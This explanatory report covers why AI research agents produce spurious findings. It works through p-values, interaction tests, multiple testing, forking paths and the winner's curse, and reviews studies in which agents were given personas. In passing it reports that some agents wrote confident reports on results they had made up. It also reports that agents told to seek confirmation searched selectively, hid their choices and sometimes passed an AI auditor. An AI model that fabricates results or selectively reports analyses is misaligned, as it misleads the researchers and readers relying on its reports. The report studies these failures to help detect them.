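# False discoveries by AI research assistants and the lessons of subgroup analysis

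## What do AI research assistants do, and what makes a discovery spurious?

An AI research agent is a language-model system that chooses analyses, runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next and what to report. Scientists already use such agents on data from fields such as economics, genomics and astronomy, and an agent can try far more analyses than a person would have time for. Some of the patterns it reports will be false discoveries, which appear in one dataset but not in the next. Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades in subgroup claims, which are claims that an effect differs between kinds of people or cases, for instance that a drug works in men but not in women. A researcher who divides the patients in a clinical trial in enough ways will probably find some group in which the drug seems to work especially well, even if it works equally well in everyone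 or doesn't work at all.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. In a survey of social scientists from early 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was highest among economists, at 39%.

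### The working loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program executes the model's commands and returns the output to it, so that the next command can depend on the last result. A run is one pass from the first instruction to the final answer, and a log is the record of every message, command and result in that run.

Suppose an economist asks an agent whether a rise in the minimum wage caused job losses, and points it to a folder of employment data. The agent opens the files, proposes an analysis, writes the code, runs it and reads the estimate. Then it revises the analysis, perhaps by dropping workers with incomplete records or adding a control for the season, and runs the code again. After some number of rounds, it selects a result and writes it up.

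Running the code is mechanical, but the data can influence almost every other step in this loop. The agent has usually looked at the files before it proposes its first analysis, so even its first hypothesis may be partly based on a pattern it noticed there. It revises the analysis in response to an estimate, makes its selection after seeing several estimates, and then chooses which of them to mention in the write-up.

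The instructions determine how much the agent decides for itself. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, fixed the dataset, the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but their agents still had to decide how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which other variables to adjust for and what kind of model to fit. At the other extreme, *Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes an agent that receives only a table and an outcome. It proposes directions, tests them on samples of the data to save computation, then refines the promising ones on the full dataset. This agent uses the data to choose its question as well as its method.

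Longer-running systems repeat the loop many times. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system of the same name that runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses per cycle, adds the results to a shared summary, and uses that summary to propose the next batch. The developers estimate that one run does about four months of an expert's work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) lets a scientist pick or rewrite the hypothesis between rounds. This adds human judgement, but the scientist has just read the earlier results, so their choice depends on the data as much as the agent's does.

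The agent in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) may adjust its code on one part of the data, but it gets only one attempt on a held-back part, and it must find the effect in both. This is better than testing everything on the same data. But a list of accepted and rejected claims guides the agent's next proposals, and that list depends partly on the held-back data, so after a few rounds those data are no longer completely unseen.

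### P-values, intervals and power

Most of these systems judge a pattern with a statistical test, and the usual test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings, the first of which is that a p-value of 0.01 means the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. This is wrong because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also give the probability that it is.

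A false positive is a reported effect where no effect exists. When there is no effect and the researcher chose the analysis beforehand, the p-value is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, as Horgan (2021), in *p value variability and subgroup testing*, explains, and so it falls below 0.05 one time in twenty. In symbols, for a threshold α,

Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α.

That rate applies only to tests of effects that don't exist. The share of significant findings that are wrong can be much higher.

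Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Horgan gives the example of an experiment with 12 volunteers in each of two groups and a true difference of 1.2 standard deviations, which has 80% power. One in five such experiments will miss the effect, and about 8% will produce a p-value above 0.2, which most readers would take to mean there is no effect. If two experiments with 80% power test the same real effect, there is a 32% chance that only one of them will find a significant result.

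A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, meaning that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject them. If researchers computed such intervals in many valid studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval is often more informative than the p-value because its width shows how imprecise a small study's estimate is.

All of this rests on an assumption that people seldom state. Greenland and colleagues count among the conditions for a valid p-value that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. The working loop of an AI agent breaks that condition as a matter of course. In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent studying the minimum wage can look at teenagers or at adults, and it reports on teenagers because their employment seems to respond more. The test for teenagers would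 have been fine had someone named teenagers in advance. Write Q for the analysis the agent ends up choosing and q for the one on teenagers. The guarantee that the reader needs is now

Pr(p ≤ α | Q = q) ≤ α,

and it generally fails, because the agent tends to choose q in just those datasets where chance has made the effect among teenagers look large. If neither group had any effect and the agent always reported the smaller of two independent p-values, it would find significance almost 10% of the time instead of 5%.

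An agent can make a spurious discovery without bad intent, even if it describes its analysis accurately and codes it correctly. It may even have run only one test, but chosen that test after looking at the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

This is the reason for the old distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. In exploratory work, the analyst uses the data to form hypotheses, while in confirmatory work the analyst tests a hypothesis with a method settled before seeing the outcomes. The code and the p-value may be identical in both cases. Because the difference is in the order of events, nobody can tell from a finished table which kind of analysis produced it.

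*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction at Meta, where an agent helps staff analyse experiments on the company's products. An engineer may look anywhere for the cause of an odd-looking number, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began.

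### Chance, bias and plain error

A finding can be spurious because of chance. Any sample differs a little from the population it came from, and some of those differences look like effects. Such a finding tends to disappear in new data, because a new sample differs from the population in different ways.

Bias is harder to remove than chance error because it is a systematic distortion. Its best-known form is confounding, in which a third factor produces the apparent link between two others. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, work through an invented set of ten trials of a blood-pressure drug. The six high-dose trials show a clear reduction in deaths and the four low-dose trials show none. The test for a difference between them gives p = 0.00023, so chance is a poor explanation. But the high-dose trials may also have enrolled different patients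 or differed in some other way, and that might explain the result instead of the dose. More data of the same kind would make the p-value smaller without showing which explanation is right.

Mistakes can also produce spurious results. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw some agents write confident reports on results they had made up. At Meta, an agent took ten minutes to trace an anomalous measure to double counting on days when versions of an experiment rotated. Gunsilius and colleagues reanalysed a published dataset on immigration and support for welfare and found that the distributed file assigned some respondents to the wrong country, probably through a faulty merge. Their results were much the same on the corrected file, so an error in the data need not mean a false finding, but someone has to check the data and code to know whether it does.

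An agent can fail in any of these ways, and a single finding can suffer from all of them. The system built by Daley and colleagues guards well against plain error because conventional code computes every number it reports, but the model still chooses which procedures to run. The rest of this report is mainly about chance combined with selection, the problem that AI agents share most closely with medical subgroup analysis. Every dataset contains small false patterns that arise by chance, and a search picks out the largest of them.

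### Subgroup claims and the interaction test

Suppose a trial measures how many points a treatment adds to patients' health scores. It adds 10 points in men and 4 in women, each with a standard error of 4. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. The effect is significant in men but not in women, which can easily mislead researchers into writing that the treatment works only in men.

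| | Effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 4 | 2.2 to 17.8 | 0.012 |
| Women | 4 | 4 | −3.8 to 11.8 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 6 | 5.7 | −5.1 to 17.1 | 0.29 |

But the claim is about the difference between men and women, which needs an interaction test, and neither of the first two p-values is one. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) gives the calculation for two independent estimates. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which here is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. Dividing the difference of 6 by 5.7 gives 1.06, which corresponds to p = 0.29. So the trial does not support "works in men, not in women". Both results would also fit a treatment that adds 7 points for everybody.

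It doesn't follow that men and women respond alike. The interval for the difference runs from −5 to 17, and some of those values would matter a great deal to a patient. Interaction tests have low power. A trial of this size would detect a true difference of 6 points less than one time in five. Some researchers therefore relax the threshold for interaction tests to 0.10, which Godolphin and colleagues accept if the team agrees on it in advance.

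Comparing p-values between subgroups is an easy mistake to make because a treatment that works equally well in two subgroups is often significant in only one. If a trial has 80% power, equal numbers of men and women, and the same benefit for both, each sex on its own has only about 50% power. Horgan points out that the result then has a 50% chance of being significant in one sex and not in the other.

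Altman and Bland give an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. The therapy cut the risk of fractures by 33% (p = 0.03) in trials where the women's average age was under 60, and by 12% (p = 0.22) in trials of older women. The interaction test gives p = 0.2, which is little evidence that the effect depends on age. Judging a difference by whether the confidence intervals overlap is unreliable too. Greenland and colleagues describe two intervals that overlap, from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, even though the difference between the estimates is significant at p = 0.03.

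Analysts often search trials for "responders", patients whose improvement passes some threshold. According to *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a higher share of responders in one arm does not establish that people differ in how the treatment affects them, since the average effect and random variation both influence who passes the threshold. The analyst can then split the same dataset in many ways, by age, sex, severity and so on, and has a motive to keep splitting if the trial as a whole showed no effect.

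An AI agent looking for patterns is in much the same position. When it settles on teenagers in the minimum-wage data, it has made a subgroup claim or is close to making one. The agent that Zhao and colleagues built has subgroup re-analysis among its standard tools. Subgroups can also be periods of time, as when one of Meta's experimenters asked the company's agent, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Analysts' working hours once limited how many such questions anyone could ask, but the agent answers each one in seconds.

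## How many false findings does a large search produce?

A test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of coming out significant, so an AI agent that runs hundreds of such tests is almost certain to get some false positives. The exact chance is easy to work out if the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the results of the others. At a threshold of α, each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. All m tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, so

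Pr(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

At α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests of true null hypotheses, 40% for ten, 64% for twenty and 99.4% for a hundred. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, the stroke trial ENOS had 15 subgroup interaction tests, which gave it a better than even chance of at least one false positive. Other fields run far more tests. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives the example of brain recordings from 256 electrodes that each measure voltage 500 times a second, producing 128,000 values per second.

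In a large search, at least one false positive is nearly certain, so the expected number of false positives is more informative than the probability of getting any. If none of the effects exist, the expected number is mα, where m is the number of tests and α is the significance threshold. At α = 0.05, that is one false positive in twenty tests and fifty in a thousand.

### Correlated tests

Analyses of a single dataset are rarely independent. An agent that tests a drug in women, then in women over 60, then in women over 65 reuses many of the same patients. If chance makes the drug look better than it is in one of these groups, it probably does so in the others too.

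Correlation between tests changes the chance of getting at least one false positive but not the expected number, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts are related. *Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) relies on this fact in planning gene studies, where dependence between genes leaves the mean count unchanged but positive correlation spreads the counts more widely around it. In the extreme case, twenty copies of the same test produce no false positives 95% of the time and twenty false positives 5% of the time, which is still an average of one.

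Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, worked out a case between these extremes. Researchers often test a trial's data repeatedly as patients accumulate, and each test includes all the patients from the previous ones. With twenty such tests of two equally good treatments, the chance of at least one significant difference is 25%, compared with 64% for independent tests. The average is still one false positive per trial, so trials with at least one false positive must have about four on average.

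With thousands of tests, this clumping can be dramatic. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the labels in real biological datasets so that any differences between groups were due to chance, then applied a standard correction for multiple testing. In most of their experiments, over 95% of the datasets gave no findings, as the correction is meant to ensure, but the remaining few sometimes gave huge numbers. In one type of data, as many as 85% of the measured substances appeared to differ between groups. Hundreds of findings can therefore all be false, although biologists tend to assume they can't. A long list of findings from an agent may likewise all come from one accident of sampling.

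### Counting the subgroups

Suppose a trial records 89 yes/no characteristics for each patient, such as whether they smoke or have diabetes, and that the treatment has no effect on anyone. Each characteristic defines two subgroups, so there are 178. There are also 89 × 88 / 2 = 3,916 pairs of characteristics, and each pair defines four subgroups (smokers with diabetes, smokers without it, and so on), which adds 15,664. If an agent tests the treatment in all 15,842 subgroups at the 5% level, it will find about 790 significant results on average.

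These subgroups overlap so much that the actual number of false findings in any one trial could be far from 790. Interaction tests would shorten the first list to 89 tests, since comparing smokers with non-smokers takes only one, but each test would still have a 5% error rate.

Human researchers report far fewer subgroups than this. Among 524 trials in chronic diseases that reported subgroup findings, 30% covered a single subgroup and 39% covered six or more, according to *Description of subgroup reporting in clinical trials of chronic diseases*. The researchers may also have examined subgroups that they did not report.

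AI systems already run searches of this kind. In *When a failed trial isn't a failed drug*, Foster describes how the company NetraMark used its AI system to search a failed trial of the Alzheimer's drug solanezumab for patients who had benefited. The system found two such groups, one with about 46% of the 824 participants and the other with about a quarter. It defines each subgroup by one to four variables, a limit that would still allow about 40 million subgroups with 89 yes/no characteristics. The system also screens its candidates for stability and clinical sense, so one cannot infer its error rate from that number. Foster notes that the findings for both groups still need to be corrected for multiple testing and confirmed in independent data.

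### The share of findings that are true

So far we have assumed that none of the effects are real. In practice an agent will also test some true hypotheses, and the reader of its report wants to know what share of its findings are true.

Suppose an agent tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and each test has 50% power. It detects 50 of the 100 real effects. Of the 9,900 false hypotheses, 5% come out significant, which adds 495 false positives. The agent therefore has 545 findings, of which 9% are true.

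Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made the general formula famous, while crediting it to earlier authors. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested. Then

share of findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + α).

A finding is more likely to be true than false only if power × R is greater than α, where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses tested. With 50% power and the usual α of 0.05, there must be more than one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. The table shows how much the chance that a finding is true depends on the quality of the hypotheses.

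| Share of the 10,000 hypotheses that are true | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 250 | 91% |
| 10% | 500 | 450 | 53% |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 1% |

Wide searches tend to belong near the bottom of this table. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* puts the prior probability at about 50% for the treatment in a randomised trial and at perhaps one in 100,000 for a single gene variant in a search of the whole genome. An agent with good background knowledge might choose hypotheses with a prior probability above 1%, but one that tries every combination of columns probably won't.

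Genetics provides a rough check on these figures. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) recounts that researchers had studied 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases at least three times each, and that only six (4%) replicated consistently. Some of the others may have been real but failed to replicate because the later studies were too small.

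Ioannidis also added a term for bias, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as findings anyway. If that share is 10%, the example above gives 55 true findings and about 1,436 false ones, so fewer than 4% are true.

The claim that most published findings are false met strong objections. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, pointed out that it depends on prior probabilities nobody can know. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, called the argument partly circular, because the only kinds of study that came out as more likely true than false were those to which Ioannidis had given a prior probability of at least 50%. They also thought the bias term was far too powerful, and they objected to treating all significant results as equally strong. The strength of a result matters a lot in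 the example of 10,000 hypotheses. About 10 of the false hypotheses would give a p-value of 0.001 or less, but so would about 9 of the true ones, so nearly half of these findings would be true.

Goodman and Greenland also rejected the idea that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields with many competing teams. They argued that more studies produce more false claims but don't raise the proportion of claims that are false. Likewise, if an agent runs twice as many tests on equally plausible hypotheses, its true and false findings both double, and the share that are true stays at 9%. That share falls if the extra hypotheses are less plausible, or if the agent makes many attempts at each one and reports the best.

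Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formula works with any p-value, and that even without bias most findings from outside large randomised trials would probably be false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses a different simplification, which is that the formula sorts hypotheses into true and false although real effects come in all sizes. The dispute is over which numbers to put into the formula, not the formula itself, and for an AI agent's search those numbers are mostly guesses.

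### The winner's curse

Even when a search finds a real effect, the estimated size will probably be too large. Suppose the treatment in the example of men and women really adds 7 points for everybody, and an analyst estimates its effect in one subgroup with the same standard error of 4. The estimate has to be at least 7.84 to be significant at the 5% level, which is more than the true effect. The significant estimates will average about 10.7.

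Choosing among subgroups makes this worse. If the analyst looks at twenty separate subgroups of this size, the highest estimate will be about 14.5 on average and the lowest about −0.5. The treatment then seems to work very well in one kind of patient and not at all in another, even though everybody gains the same 7 points. The highest estimate is usually the highest partly because of luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

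A treatment with no effect can look impressive too. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, calculate how large the best result typically is when there is nothing to find. It is about 2.3 standard errors above zero among 100 independent analyses, 3.1 among 1,000 and 3.7 among 10,000. With a standard error of 4, those are apparent benefits of about 9, 12 and 15 points. The best result grows slowly with the number of analyses, but this offers little protection when an agent can run a hundred times as many with almost no extra effort.

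### Why a larger dataset doesn't solve the problem

More data raises power and shrinks the standard error, which reduces the exaggeration. But each test's false positive rate stays at 5%, because chance differences are smaller in a larger sample but smaller differences also reach significance. If the agent with 10,000 hypotheses had enough data to detect every real effect, it would have 100 true findings and still 495 false ones. The share of true findings would rise only from 9% to 17%.

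In observational data, where nobody assigned people to groups at random, a larger sample can even increase the number of false findings. *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes* (Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues, 2007) examined 96 behavioural, social and physical health characteristics of 4,286 British women aged 60 to 79, testing all 4,560 pairs for a correlation. By chance alone, 228 pairs should have been significant at the 5% level, but 2,447 were, more than half.

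Most of these correlations were tiny, with a median of 0.08 among the significant ones. At that size, one characteristic accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. A study of 100 people would usually miss a correlation that small, but one of 4,286 people easily detects it. With a million people, even a correlation of 0.002 would be significant.

These are not chance findings, and many of them would probably turn up again in another group of British women. But it would be a mistake to read them as cause and effect, because income, diet, smoking and illness tend to go together. The study's genetic data are a useful comparison because genes are largely free of this confounding. Among 253 pairs of gene variants, 14 were significantly associated at the 5% level, very close to the 12.7 expected by chance.

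A stricter threshold doesn't remove confounding either. At a threshold of 0.0001, chance should have produced less than one significant pair among the 4,560, but Davey Smith and colleagues found 1,378. Methods such as the Bonferroni correction and control of the false discovery rate account only for chance, so an agent could apply them correctly to a large observational dataset and still report hundreds of misleading links.

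### How much evidence is left after a search

Kamitani and Shirakawa ask how far a convincing result should change a reader's mind. They measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a convincing result if the effect is real divided by the probability of one if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds that the effect is real by this ratio gives the new odds.

In the main example, an analysis has a 90% chance of looking convincing if the effect is real and a 2% chance if it is not. A convincing result is therefore 45 times as likely when the effect is real (0.9 / 0.02 = 45). It would raise a hypothesis's chance of being true from 1% to 31%.

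Now suppose the agent ran twenty independent analyses and reported the best one. If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one analysis looks convincing is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.33, or about 2.7, so a convincing result raises the hypothesis's chance of being true from 1% to less than 3%. Kamitani and Shirakawa keep the 0.9 fixed, although running more analyses also makes a real effect more likely to be detected. This makes little difference, because the ratio would be only about 3 even if a real effect were certain to look convincing. With about 35 analyses, at least one convincing result is more likely than not even when there is no real effect.

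Ioannidis's formula is the same calculation, with power divided by α as the ratio. In the example of 10,000 hypotheses, this ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, which raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 1% to 9%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa use "phantom evidence" to mean the gap between how strong a result seems and how strong it is. A detailed, fluent report may impress readers because it looks like one success out of a million possible outputs, when the system could only have produced about fifty. Polishing the report adds no evidence, and similar results add less than independent ones would. If the results have a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, a hundred of them provide about as much evidence as nine independent results, and a thousand provide about as much as ten.

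The figure of 2.7 assumes that the analyses are independent and that someone can count them. Kamitani and Shirakawa admit that there is no unique way to count them, since the count depends on which analyses the agent could have tried. Gunsilius and colleagues avoid counting by rerunning an agent on many subsamples of its data. They calculate a "selection multiplier", which is how often the agent picks the original analysis when that analysis's p-value is at least as favourable as it was originally, divided by how often the agent picks that analysis overall. The multiplier equals 1 if the results don't influence the choice. For an agent that always reports the smallest of m independent p-values, it is slightly less than m when that p-value is small.

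The method was first tested on a simple program that looked at six independent outcomes and chose the smallest p-value 80% of the time. Its multiplier was typically about 3.5. When a real agent studied immigration and support for welfare, it ran six related regressions and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate". Its multiplier was 2.42, whereas always choosing the smallest p-value from six independent tests would have given about 5.8. The multiplier was probably lower partly because the six outcomes overlapped and partly because the agent didn't always choose the smallest p-value. In this case, treating the six regressions as independent would have made the correction too large. The actual correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the result stayed significant.

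Open-ended searches were much worse. Gunsilius and colleagues gave an agent simulated data on an employment programme that had no effect, and asked for a compelling finding. There were nine outcomes, each measured at two points in time, and the agent could also choose which participants to include and which variables to adjust for. The typical multiplier was between 17 and 19, about what one would expect from an agent that always reports the best of twenty or more independent tests. The individual tests were sound. When the researchers took analyses that agents had chosen in these simulations and ran them on new data with no effects, the results were significant between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected of a valid test.

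## How can one reported analysis hide many others?

If an agent runs hundreds of tests, we can count them, but forking paths may leave nothing to count. Gelman and Loken (2013) warned in *The garden of forking paths* that such paths can mislead even honest researchers who have a hypothesis in advance.

Suppose a treatment has no effect, and an analyst compares treated with untreated patients. The treated patients did slightly better, so she runs a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and has a 5% chance of finding one by accident. If they had done slightly worse, she would have tested for harm instead. She runs only one test, and that test is valid on its own. But across all the datasets she might have received, she would report an effect 10% of the time, 5% for benefit and 5% for harm. If she first looks at a chart of four equally large age groups and tests only the one with the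 biggest difference in either direction, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%.

This happens because a p-value compares the observed result with the results that other datasets would have given, so it also depends on what the analyst would have done with those datasets.

An analyst who looks at the data and tests only the most striking comparison ends up with the same result as one who tests every comparison and reports the smallest p-value, so the error rate can be the same. Readers often take the first practice for ordinary multiple testing. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), the economics student Michael Wiebe raises the question with Gelman. One of Gelman and Loken's examples concerns partisan differences in maths skills, where the researchers might have reported an effect in men but not women, or the reverse. Wiebe would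 call that running many regressions and reporting the significant ones. But an analyst who chose a single comparison by looking at the data has no unreported tests. A complete log of an AI agent's tests would therefore reveal multiple testing but not this kind of selection, unless it also showed what the agent had looked at before choosing.

Some choices that depend on the data do little harm. Rubin (2017), writing on *the garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire because it agrees poorly with the other questions in that sample. With another sample, the researcher might have kept it. But if that agreement is unrelated to the difference between treated and untreated people, the test that follows still has an error rate of about 5%. The rate goes up when whatever guides the choice also affects the p-value, as the direction of the difference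 did in the example above.

In 2011, the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn described "researcher degrees of freedom", the ordinary choices that can inflate error rates, such as when to stop collecting data and which variables to adjust for. A specification is one complete set of such choices, covering the outcome, sample, covariates, model and test.

### Many teams, one dataset

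We can't observe the analyses a researcher would have run on other data, but we can give one dataset to many researchers and see how much their choices differ. In a 2018 study, 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) recounts that the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, so one team found slightly lower odds of a red card for these players and another found almost three times the odds.

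In a later study, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the recorded differences between the teams and their methods explained only about 5% of the variation.

In these studies, a team that wanted to pick its result could have chosen from many answers, and a reader who saw only one team's paper would not have known how widely the answers varied. The studies don't show that any team did pick its result.

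### Telling agents what to find

With AI agents, researchers can repeat such studies thousands of times and change one thing about the analyst while keeping the rest fixed. Bertran and colleagues did this with 4,946 runs on three datasets. The first was the red-card data. The second came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to finish a task. The third came from American election surveys, and the agents used it to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. The agents ran on two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Qwen, a Chinese family of language models.

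Each agent's prompt also included one of five personas, which described the attitude the agent should take. A separate AI auditor then read the full transcript of every run and checked, among other things, that the reported numbers matched the code's output. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

| Persona | What the prompt added | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
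| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a paper depends on it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, but maximise support by any means and keep quiet about it | 57% |

On every dataset, a larger share of runs supported the hypothesis with the strongly confirmation-seeking persona than with the negative one. The gap was 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for the programming trial. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Even among the TV news runs that passed, some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

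Most of the gap came from the two confirmation-seeking personas. Their prompts instructed the agent to search exhaustively, use one-sided tests, skip corrections for multiple testing and present the single most supportive specification. The negative and positive personas, which expressed only an expectation, differed modestly from each other. So the figures of 34 and 66 points mainly measure how far an agent can shift a result when asked, and are much weaker evidence of what happens when a user merely hopes for a certain answer.

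More than four in ten of the confirmation-seeking runs passed the audit, even though the auditor could read everything the agent had done.

Most readers have only the written report. Balaji and colleagues compared the agents' code with their prose in 204 of the red-card runs. From the prose alone, they could recover about 64% of the analytic decisions, compared with 53% for the human teams whose code was available. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared only in the code. The choice most closely linked to whether a run found bias was how it calculated the standard errors, a detail that many readers would skip.

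### Telling agents only what to believe

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether giving an AI agent a belief is enough to shift its results. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and gave each to 20 agents, for a total of 160. Each persona stated a belief in a short paragraph and ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously, and no prompt asked for a particular result.

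Every agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, and it could see all its earlier results when planning the next round. At the end it chose one of the 100 specifications as its main finding.

The agents could be compared with people on the immigration question because 42 of the human teams had a recorded view on immigration. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point, and the average estimates of the anti- and pro-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points in the same direction, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The agents differed more than the human teams in statistical significance, with a gap in z-scores (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.7 compared with 0.6.

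Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures across countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still disagreed by 0.8 points, or 40% of the gap on the real data, and this difference can only have come from the agents' choices. A gap also remained when the researchers switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when they fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance.

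Most of these analyses passed review. An AI reviewer built on a different model passed 137 of the 160 (86%), with similar pass rates for analyses by the opposing personas. On a random sample of 40, a majority of three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics passed 31 (78%).

These pass rates don't establish that the analyses were good. Another AI agent had already checked each analysis and repaired any faulty standard errors. The reviewers then judged from a summary of one specification whether a competent researcher could defend it, which is a lower bar than being right. The human reviewers also agreed with one another only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the reviews do show that a reviewer who sees only the chosen specification is unlikely to notice how the agent chose it.

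### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged all 100 specifications, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their averages then drifted apart round by round as they explored different kinds of analysis. At the end, the agents tended to select a specification that suited their persona better than the average one from their last round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

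One example of exploration is the choice of how to measure immigration. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants (the foreign-born share of the population) or the flow (net migration over a period). Both are reasonable, but they tend to give opposite answers in these data. After adjustment for the other choices, using a stock measure cut the odds of a positive effect on support for welfare to about a ninth, while using a flow measure multiplied them by about five. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows and about 0.6 times the odds of using stocks. An agent could therefore favor its belief through its choice of measure, well before it chose a result to report.

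The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents with opposing personas ran almost the same simple regression and got similar, slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and proposed comparing each country only with itself over time. That is a sensible idea, and it didn't favour the pro-immigration side, since across all the logged specifications it made a positive result slightly less likely. The bias was therefore in which result got the extra scrutiny, rather than in the method proposed.

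Reporting the average of everything an agent tried would remove the effect of selection but not the effect of exploration, because the analyses in the log already lean towards the agent's belief. Pooling the logs of agents with different beliefs gives a more balanced picture. Miao and colleagues combined the logs of pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents, and 71% of the 4,392 specifications that passed review gave a negative estimate. They use this collection to calculate an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run.

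### Agents that a belief barely moved

*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, got a different result on the same immigration question. The researchers ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under several prompts. One prompt told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Adding this belief raised the number of runs that supported the hypothesis from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. The share of estimates that were significantly negative stayed at about 19% for Claude Code and rose from 23% to 26% for Codex. None of these changes was statistically significant.

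The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because several differences in design would make a belief matter more in the first. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. The agents in the first study were also told to recall their perspective before every round, and they had to fit 100 specifications and then pick one. In the second study, the agents wrote a plan before the analysis and delivered a table of all their models. Alizadeh and colleagues compared estimates across that whole table, so their comparison left out the selection of a single headline result. With only 20 runs per prompt, a rise from 10% to 25% could also be real. Newer models may be harder to sway too, but these experiments can't separate that from the other differences.

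In these three studies, a belief seems to do the most damage when an agent has to search widely and then report one result, though I would not state this as a general law. The modest effect of expectations alone in Bertran and colleagues' runs also fits this pattern.

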